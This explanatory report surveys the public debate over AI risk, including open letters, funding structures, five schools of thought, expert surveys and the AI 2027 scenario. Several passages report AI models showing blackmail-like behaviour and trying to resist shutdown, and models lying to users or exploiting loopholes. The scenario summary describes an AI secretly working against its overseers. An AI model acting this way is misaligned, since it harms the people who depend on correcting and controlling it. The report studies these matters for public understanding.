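# Public positions on AI risk and the role of industry funding in shaping them

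## What is the argument over AI risk about, and how did it become public?

The argument over AI risk is about whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do severe harm, and what companies and governments should do in response. Computer scientists, company executives, investors, philanthropists, civil-rights campaigners and politicians take part. Some want AI built as fast as possible, while others want binding rules, a slowdown or an outright ban. Others think talk of catastrophe distracts from harm AI already does, or expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary law to be sufficient. Until late 2022, most of the argument was among specialists. It has since reached legislatures, elections and stock-market filings, and people on every side now accuse their opponents of saying what their funders want to hear.

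### Advanced AI and the companies that build it

"Advanced AI" has no fixed definition, but people in the debate mostly use it for general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's best, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding term. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, describes AGI in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached either level. This complicates timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, because two forecasters who agree about the technology can give different dates if their definitions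 differ. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, with no probability attached unless its author gives one.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills everyone. Existential risk also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Neither requires AI to be malicious. Someone could misuse a model, for instance to help build a weapon, or a system could competently pursue the wrong goal. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students who interviewed AI experts for *Why They're Worried* (2023), illustrate the second possibility with a racing game in which a program told to maximise its score may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. The fear is that a far more capable system would pursue a badly specified goal in the real world, and that its makers could not correct it in time. Researchers call getting an AI system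 to do what people actually want "alignment".

Estimates of how likely such an outcome is are personal judgements rather than measurements. In early 2024, Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

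Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, is a frontier company, one of the few that train the most capable AI models. It is also the clearest current case of a company that both sells AI and warns about it. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it offers them shares. Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) that 93 of its 335 pages list things that could go wrong, compared with 38 pages for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that AI models, including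 its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

A company might do both for several reasons, which can all apply at once. One is that US law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could hurt investors, and having disclosed a danger helps it defend itself if shareholders later sue. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of what executives believe than the same warning made voluntarily. Legal caution does not explain everything here, though, since Mills knew of no other modern company that had gone so far. The founders may also think that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that it is better for careful people to build it.

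The remaining reason is commercial. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and a warning about a product's power also advertises that power. Critics call this "doom marketing". They got a new example in June 2026, when Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, only days after it had filed confidentially to go public (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). Anthropic said its global peers would have to agree to a slowdown and someone would have to be able to enforce it. A slowdown on those terms would hurt Anthropic much less than stopping alone. But warnings can also lead to regulation, which counts against the marketing theory, because Anthropic lists "sweeping regulatory responses" among the threats to its own business. Enthusiasts face a similar temptation.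 Scott Rosenberg, Axios's managing editor for technology, argues that believing in AI's immense power, whether to save or to destroy, flatters everyone who works on it.

### From specialists to the public

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free research preview to collect users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Anyone with a browser could now form an opinion of a technology that had mostly concerned researchers.

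Less than four months later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but it did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to agree on shared safety rules. The institute cited both near and distant dangers, from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

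By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The laboratories did not pause. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 within two months. The institute's count is probably the better one to use because it keeps the list, although pranksters added false names at the start, after the letter leaked early.

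Most of the signatories did not help write the letter, though press coverage tended to treat them as a bloc. The institute explained that its staff had written it in consultation with a few experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign.

Struckman and Kupiec investigated why people had signed the letter. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. From 143 emails they received 37 contributions and held 21 interviews. Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read all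 of it. Only a few shared the letter's focus on threats to human existence. The others talked more about disinformation, fraud, unemployment, badly paid data workers, and the concentration of power in a handful of companies.

They signed anyway, for reasons other than the pause itself. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful in a race that no company could leave on its own. Others hoped to get the attention of regulators or the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

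This was a paper for a university course, with a small sample that its authors call biased. About three quarters of the people they contacted contributed nothing, and those with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves. The study cannot show what share of all signatories disagreed with the letter, but it does show that prominent experts signed a text whose central demand and reasoning they did not accept. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what the signer believes. It is still some evidence, because all the participants thought AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left AI entirely to the free market.

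On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence that says mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for people to voice such concerns and to see how many others shared them. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the heads of three frontier companies among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The signatories also included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with professors from Chinese universities and scholars of climate change, pandemics and nuclear technology. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

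The one-sentence statement contains less to disagree with than the pause letter, so signing it is probably better evidence that someone believes in the stated risk. It is very little evidence of which policies they support, because the statement gives no probability, date or remedy. A chief executive could sign it without changing the company's plans. Musk signed the far more demanding pause letter, and Axios noted that within a year he was racing to release an AI model of his own.

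The audience for the argument kept growing. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The institute's site shows 134,015 signatures. A year later an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that the frontier companies were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes how fears of extinction spread well beyond the technology world.

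### The vocabulary of money

As the audience for the debate grew, so did interest in who was funding it. Much of the money in American politics moves through a few types of organization, which differ mainly in what they are legally allowed to do and how much outsiders can find out about them.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, according to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Types of nonconnected PACs*. It may spend without limit to help or defeat candidates for federal office. It may not give them money, and it must spend independently of them and their parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*. For example, a super PAC can buy advertisements for a candidate but cannot plan them with the campaign.

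A social-welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), may also campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*. How to measure "primary" is in dispute. PBS's *The Rules That Govern 501(c)(4)s* explains that such a group can generally keep its donors secret unless someone gives money expressly for a political advertisement. Super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the money may stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. For example, if a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public record can show the nonprofit's name but not its funders.

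Lobbying means contacting lawmakers or officials to influence their decisions. Professional lobbyists in Washington must register and report their clients, the issues they work on and what they earn, under the law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. They now file these reports every quarter, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. AI lobbying often concerns pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

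Research grants, salaries and company shares can create a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal stake that could bias what someone says or finds, whether or not it does. An Anthropic employee who owns shares has a conflict of interest, as do a professor whose laboratory is funded by a technology company and a campaigner whose salary comes from a donor who fears human extinction from AI. Such a conflict is a reason to check the person's work, but the work may still be sound.

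Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public. One example might be a licensing scheme so expensive that only the largest AI companies could comply. Capture depends on what the rules do, so a company has not achieved it just by asking for regulation, and a critic who alleges it needs to show what the rules did and whom they served.

### Three explanations of a link between money and views

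Suppose a philanthropist who fears extinction funds a research group, and the group publishes warnings about extinction. Or an investor in AI companies funds a think tank, and the think tank opposes AI regulation. In both cases the funder and the group it funds agree, and anyone can document the payment, but the agreement could have come about in quite different ways.

Funding may have changed a researcher's position. Someone who depends on a grant might avoid an awkward question, soften a conclusion, or sincerely come to believe what is convenient. Most accusations in the AI debate assume that funding has had some effect like this.

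Alternatively, the view may have attracted the money. Sponsors look for people who already agree with them, and those people can then hire staff, publish more and appear more often in the press. This selection effect changes what the public hears without changing anyone's mind, and it can badly distort a debate even when every speaker is honest.

A common cause may also explain both the funding and the speaker's position. The sponsor and the speaker may have studied in the same departments, worked at the same companies, or drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, so that they would agree even without the funding.

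These explanations can operate together, and they are hard to separate in a single career. By Axios' account, Amodei left OpenAI over ethical concerns and then raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic by early 2024. The concerns came before that money, so the money cannot have created them. It may have helped to keep them compatible with building AI, but the dates alone cannot show whether it did. Showing that money changed a view requires evidence that people's views changed after they were paid, or that their views differ from those of otherwise similar people who were not paid.

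## What positions do people take on advanced AI?

People who argue about advanced AI usually disagree on at least one of four questions: how capable it will become, how soon, how well people will be able to control it, and who should decide what companies build. Most public positions fall into one of five groups. The table lists each group's typical answers, although members of a group differ and some well-known people don't fit any group.

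| View | How capable? | How soon? | How controllable? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | No obvious ceiling | Soon, and the sooner the better | A tool in its owners' hands, though some would not mind if it outgrew them | Markets |
| Extinction-risk | Far beyond people at all mental work | Perhaps within years | Not with present methods | Governments, through an international ban |
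| Build-with-safeguards | Far beyond people at most mental work | Within years | Possibly, with enough research and testing | Careful developers under binding rules |
| Normal-technology | Very useful, but limited by the institutions that use it | Decades for the full effects | Yes, with ordinary engineering and law | Existing regulators, sector by sector |
| Present-harms | Less than companies advertise | A distraction from current harm | The companies are what needs controlling | The public, above all the people AI affects |

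### The accelerationist view

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible because they think the harm from delay outweighs the risks. Their two best-known texts support this view with very different arguments.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter, where a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the reasoning behind it as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to settle into forms that capture and disperse energy, and that life is one of these forms. In their view, intelligence helps living things find more energy, markets do something similar for societies by moving resources to whoever makes use of them, and people should help this process along. They argue that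 regulators have a crude model of a chaotic system and poor information about it, and suppress the variety that lets a society adapt. They expect intelligence to leave biology behind and accept this, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

The argument is weak where it moves from what the universe does to what people ought to do. One commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe "wills" that her nutrients return to the soil. Defenders of e/acc tend to answer that resistance is futile, but a prediction about who would win gives nobody a reason to approve of the outcome. The notes also dismiss the worry that people's successors might be intelligent but unconscious, on the ground that evolution would favour conscious minds, but offer no evidence for this. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*,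 a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this claim as a central point of dispute. If the claim is wrong, the future the notes welcome could contain no conscious beings.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), lists both pseudonymous authors among his "patron saints", but he doesn't base his own argument on physics, and he insists that machines will go on serving people. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that living standards depend on economic growth, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth because population and natural resources have limits. It describes AI as a general problem solver that could improve medicine and much else. Andreessen therefore calls slowing AI down "a form of murder", because people would die whom it could have saved. He wants markets to guide development because he thinks no planner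 knows enough to do it. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, and argues that the public therefore gains even when founders get very rich.

404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* included the complaint that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology as such. A more serious problem is that he counts the deaths that delaying AI would cause but not those that AI might cause. If AI could kill everyone, even a small chance of that would change his total.

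In an earlier essay, quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), Andreessen called the fear that AI will kill people "a profound category error". He argued that evolution never primed AI to fight for survival, and that AI is only code that people own and control. His argument has since been weakened, because AI models, including Anthropic's, have tried to resist being shut down. A system doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, since being switched off would hinder almost any goal it was pursuing. This doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, but whether a machine can act against its owners' wishes is now a question for experiment rather than for Andreessen's definition of AI.

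His firm's requests to government are milder than his manifesto. In 2023, he wanted companies to be free to build AI as quickly and aggressively as they liked while the state prevented regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would apply existing law on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection to anyone who uses AI, add protections for children, and require developers of more powerful models to publish basic facts such as release dates and intended uses. Congress would regulate model development, and states would police harmful uses. The firm also suggests that a federal office could test models for "the ability to evade human control", which is hard to reconcile with his calling such fears a category error.

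*The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) bases the firm's position on the principle that the law should regulate harmful use and leave model development alone. This works for fraud, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but it is much less useful against a harm like human extinction, which would leave no one to bring a case.

### The extinction-risk view

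People who hold the extinction-risk view think that if AI becomes far more capable than people, it could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that preventing this should be the top priority. The view's best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025), gives a shorter version of the argument and includes a draft treaty.

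Their argument begins with how developers make these systems. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the model performs well, so nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Developers understand little of the result and cannot directly set the model's goals. Meanwhile, models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and developers have not managed to stop them from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their instructions, or giving forbidden answers to people who phrase the request cleverly.

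Scher and colleagues argue that companies that cannot solve these problems are unlikely to solve harder ones before superintelligence arrives. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might then kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Either way, the companies would not get a second attempt.

Sceptics reply that this is extrapolation. Existing models have faults, as all software does, but the argument depends on events at a level of ability that nobody has observed, so no experiment today could prove it wrong. MIRI answers that the first clear proof might come too late to act on, and that governments do not need certainty. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely and far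 less deadly.

A 10% chance is a much weaker claim than the book's, and many people who find near-certain doom implausible can accept it. But the claim depends on 10% being a meaningful number, which advocates of the present-harms view deny.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence but does not specify how to enforce it.

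Scher and colleagues describe in detail how a halt would work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The halt might last decades.

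The draft acknowledges several drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the enforcement powers could help authoritarians. It also acknowledges that the political will does not exist. Because better algorithms let developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing, the coalition would have to restrict research too. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers are thinking about, and the research restrictions look much easier to evade.

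### The build-with-safeguards view

Several heads of frontier companies accept much of MIRI's argument but build the technology anyway. Scher and colleagues quote Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and report that Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would happen without him. Supporters of the build-with-safeguards view apply similar reasoning to policy, arguing that powerful AI is dangerous but that careful developers should still build it, under binding rules.

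Amodei has written the fullest defence of the view that cautious companies do more good at the front of the field, where they can study dangerous systems and influence the rules. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he argued that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he described the dangers, including AI that escapes control, terrorists with biological weapons and governments that use AI to entrench themselves. He still thought that stopping was unrealistic, because the method for building powerful AI is too simple and too valuable for one company's restraint to matter, and because authoritarian states would carry on even if the democracies held back together.

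OpenAI made a related case in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), arguing that gradual releases give society time to adapt and expose mistakes while the stakes are still low. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) is an example of the safeguards in practice. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The company tests its models as they approach a level and adds security or restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar schemes.

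Amodei wants governments to pass laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, adopt stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows, and limit sales of advanced chips to China. OpenAI's leaders went further in 2023 and proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities.

All of this relies on tests that can detect when a model has become dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed US federal framework and found that it depended on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The institute worried most that Congress could override state AI laws at once while the tests might take years, leaving a period with neither the state laws nor the tests in place.

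Supporters can reply that researchers learn to test advanced systems only by working with them. That is a fair point, but in making it they concede that companies are building systems faster than anyone can check them. MIRI has a more fundamental objection, which is that every careful company that joins the race adds another competitor.

Both camps think the United States would achieve little by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The camps disagree about whether a joint halt is achievable. In June 2026, Anthropic moved some way towards its critics by conditionally supporting a slowdown.

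### The normal-technology view

Unlike the camps described so far, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a large enough jump in AI's abilities would quickly transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to spread over decades, because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to reorganise around it. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they merely replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned the whole factory. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

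On control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do harm only if people give it access to things that matter, and that sensible organisations give access gradually, to systems that have proved reliable where less is at stake. They would rely on monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, which engineers already use and which work whether or not the AI has good goals.

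They ask governments to build resilience, meaning stronger defences where harm would occur. For instance, better email filters do more against AI-written phishing emails than restrictions on the model, because nothing in an innocent-looking message shows what the user will do with it. They oppose rules limiting who may have powerful models, because these would concentrate control in a few companies and make any failure there worse.

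The obvious difficulty with comparing AI to electricity is that AI may be able to do much of the work of adopting AI, including the research that improves it, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory by itself. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter from the side worried about extinction risk, thought in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but might not (*AI #195*, 2026). That month Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

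Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that mathematics is close to a best case for AI, because a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt hurts no one. Neither is true in a hospital. This answer seems right. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the expectation that ability would grow slowly, but much weaker evidence against the prediction that institutions will be slow to change. But the view's claim about control seems weaker, because it assumes that organisations will be patient about giving AI access, and companies in a hurry to beat their competitors may not be.

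### The present-harms view

Advocates of the present-harms view think the harms that matter are those already happening, such as bias, surveillance, exploited labour and concentrated power, and that the debate about superintelligence is part of the problem. The view's best-known text is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. It argues that companies train language models on vast amounts of barely examined text, so the models repeat its prejudices, use a great deal of energy, and write fluently enough that readers mistake the output for understanding. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, the four objected that the harm comes from the people and companies that deploy these systems, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible.

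*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, raises two philosophical objections to common arguments about superintelligence. The first is that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable present a choice as a fact, so the public hears a debate about how to make it safe and never gets to ask whether it wants it. The second concerns philosophers who multiply experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, so that even a 1% chance outweighs every injustice today. The paper argues that these estimates are guesses about an unprecedented event, nothing like the odds of a coin toss. It adds that the calculations look neutral because everybody opposes extinction, but they leave out rights and dignity, which do not fit into them.

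In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace all seven to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the group includes both accelerationists and those who fear extinction. In their account, both sides use imagined utopias and apocalypses to justify building unsafe systems and to turn attention away from the people AI already hurts.

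The overlap in people and ideas is real, but several critics think the label groups too much together. Ozy Brennan wrote in the magazine Asterisk that it treats distinct philosophies as one movement, and Eli Sennesh and James Hughes pointed out that some of the seven contradict each other. Even a better history of these ideas would not show whether advanced AI is controllable, though it may explain why rich people like them.

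AlgorithmWatch wants rights and evidence, rather than forecasts, to guide policy. It develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, investigates discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI, and tests products. In a testing project on elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates.

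Someone worried about extinction will say that a future danger can still be real and that an uncertain probability is not zero. AlgorithmWatch partly agrees. It says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to letting one of them override everything else. Loi and colleagues add that rights violations can weaken a democracy until it cannot deal with any great threat, so protecting rights now is also a defence against catastrophe.

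Their criticism is strong against arguments that multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future people. It is weaker against Scher and colleagues, who start from a 10% risk and need to count only the people alive today. The 10% figure is based on opinion, as is any lower figure.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" suggests a system that only recombines what it has read. Bender's claim that language models do not understand what they write is partly about meaning, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not settle that question. Anyone who concludes from her claim that language models cannot produce new knowledge is now mistaken. The rest of the view does not depend on AI being weak, because a more capable system can discriminate or spy more effectively.

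### People who fit none of the five

Two of the most prominent critics of language models disagree about regulation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that models trained mainly on text will never reach human-level intelligence because they do not learn how the physical world works. He expects other designs to reach it and engineers to build guardrails into them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. He opposes regulating research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also considers language models a dead end by themselves. But he signed the pause letter and asked the US Senate in 2023 for a new AI regulator, because he thinks it is dangerous to use unreliable systems widely.

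Many experts shared their doubts. Only 27% of those Field surveyed agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, and one wrote that language models lack the reasoning to synthesise new knowledge. Mathematical results from 2026 have refuted that last claim, but not LeCun's point about the physical world or Marcus's about reliability. Marcus has also long said that neural networks need to work alongside systems that follow explicit logical rules. A program that checks every line of a proof is such a system, so he can fairly count the results as partial support.

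The populist opposition of 2026 starts from the question of who should decide, and can leave the other three questions open. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI in American politics, describes "AI Populists" on the left, who think the problem is who controls AI and not the technology itself. "MAGA Populists" on the right share their distrust of the large technology companies. Both groups oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are poor evidence of what the public thinks about extinction, because a resident can vote against a data centre without having any opinion on superintelligence.

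*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows how wide such an alliance can be. Its sponsors describe it as a declaration for keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations appear on its page, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The page also lists the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaign on catastrophic risk. These groups can all want people in charge without agreeing on what threatens this. A teachers' union may be thinking of jobs and classrooms, a Christian group of family life, and Pause AI of human survival.

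### The same policy for different reasons

Alliances like this are common because a policy rarely depends on all four questions at once. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly to prevent an AI takeover, but they note that people who don't worry about takeover might support it because it would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and the danger of war. The superintelligence statement drew that kind of support. Its signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

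Opponents of strict controls also have different reasons for their views. Andreessen's firm objects to heavy rules on model developers because only large companies can afford to comply. Narayanan and Kapoor object to limits on who may hold a powerful model because society would then depend on a few companies never failing. Both want many developers, but Andreessen wants them to speed up AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change either way and care more about what happens when something fails.

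Testing also appeals to both sides. Under the build-with-safeguards view, a bad test result should trigger tighter restrictions. a16z wants a federal office to measure dangerous abilities so that governments respond to "evidence, not headlines", which could in practice mean fewer restrictions. Both sides could support the same testing office, then disagree over it once the first results came in.

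### What divides the experts

Field tried to find out which beliefs lie behind experts' disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements, said how well they knew various technical terms, read a short text chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

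The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and gave safety research more weight. Views on controllability were also related to policy preferences. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving system was 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build it.

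More respondents held intermediate views than the two clusters suggest. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time.

Field's main explanation for the split is that many experts do not know the safety literature. Sixty-three percent of the experts knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

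That fits his explanation, but it fits the reverse equally well, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at -0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Only the randomly assigned reading could have shown cause and effect, and respondents' opinions barely moved whether they read an argument about AI risk or an ordinary news article. A few minutes' reading is a mild test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. The most worried respondents also had a gap in their knowledge, as they knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

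About nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not respond, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to respond. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded his work. The averages he reports for these researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably seven of them.

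## Which forecasts compete, and how have they reached policymakers?

Published forecasts of when AI will match people at mental work range from 2026 to well past 2050. Heads of frontier AI companies tend to give the earliest dates and large panels of experts much later ones, while some economists focus more on how fast businesses will change. These forecasters use different methods and often answer different questions, so dates decades apart can conflict less than they seem to. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, reached the US vice president within two months of publication.

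### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, until AI is improving AI far faster than people could. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the people in charge slow down after discovering that the AI is working against them.

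Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team knew of no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. Detail makes a scenario easier to criticise but less likely to come true in full. If a scenario makes twenty independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 12%.

The authors were never confident about the year 2027 either. At publication, Kokotajlo thought it was the single most likely year for AI to start improving itself explosively. His median was 2028, meaning he put the chance of this happening by then at 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, the co-author who writes that newsletter, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

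The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* explains why the median was later than the mode. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each is unlikely, so none belongs in the most likely story. But if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens, and any of them could delay AI.

Almost a million people visited the project's website in the first few weeks. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

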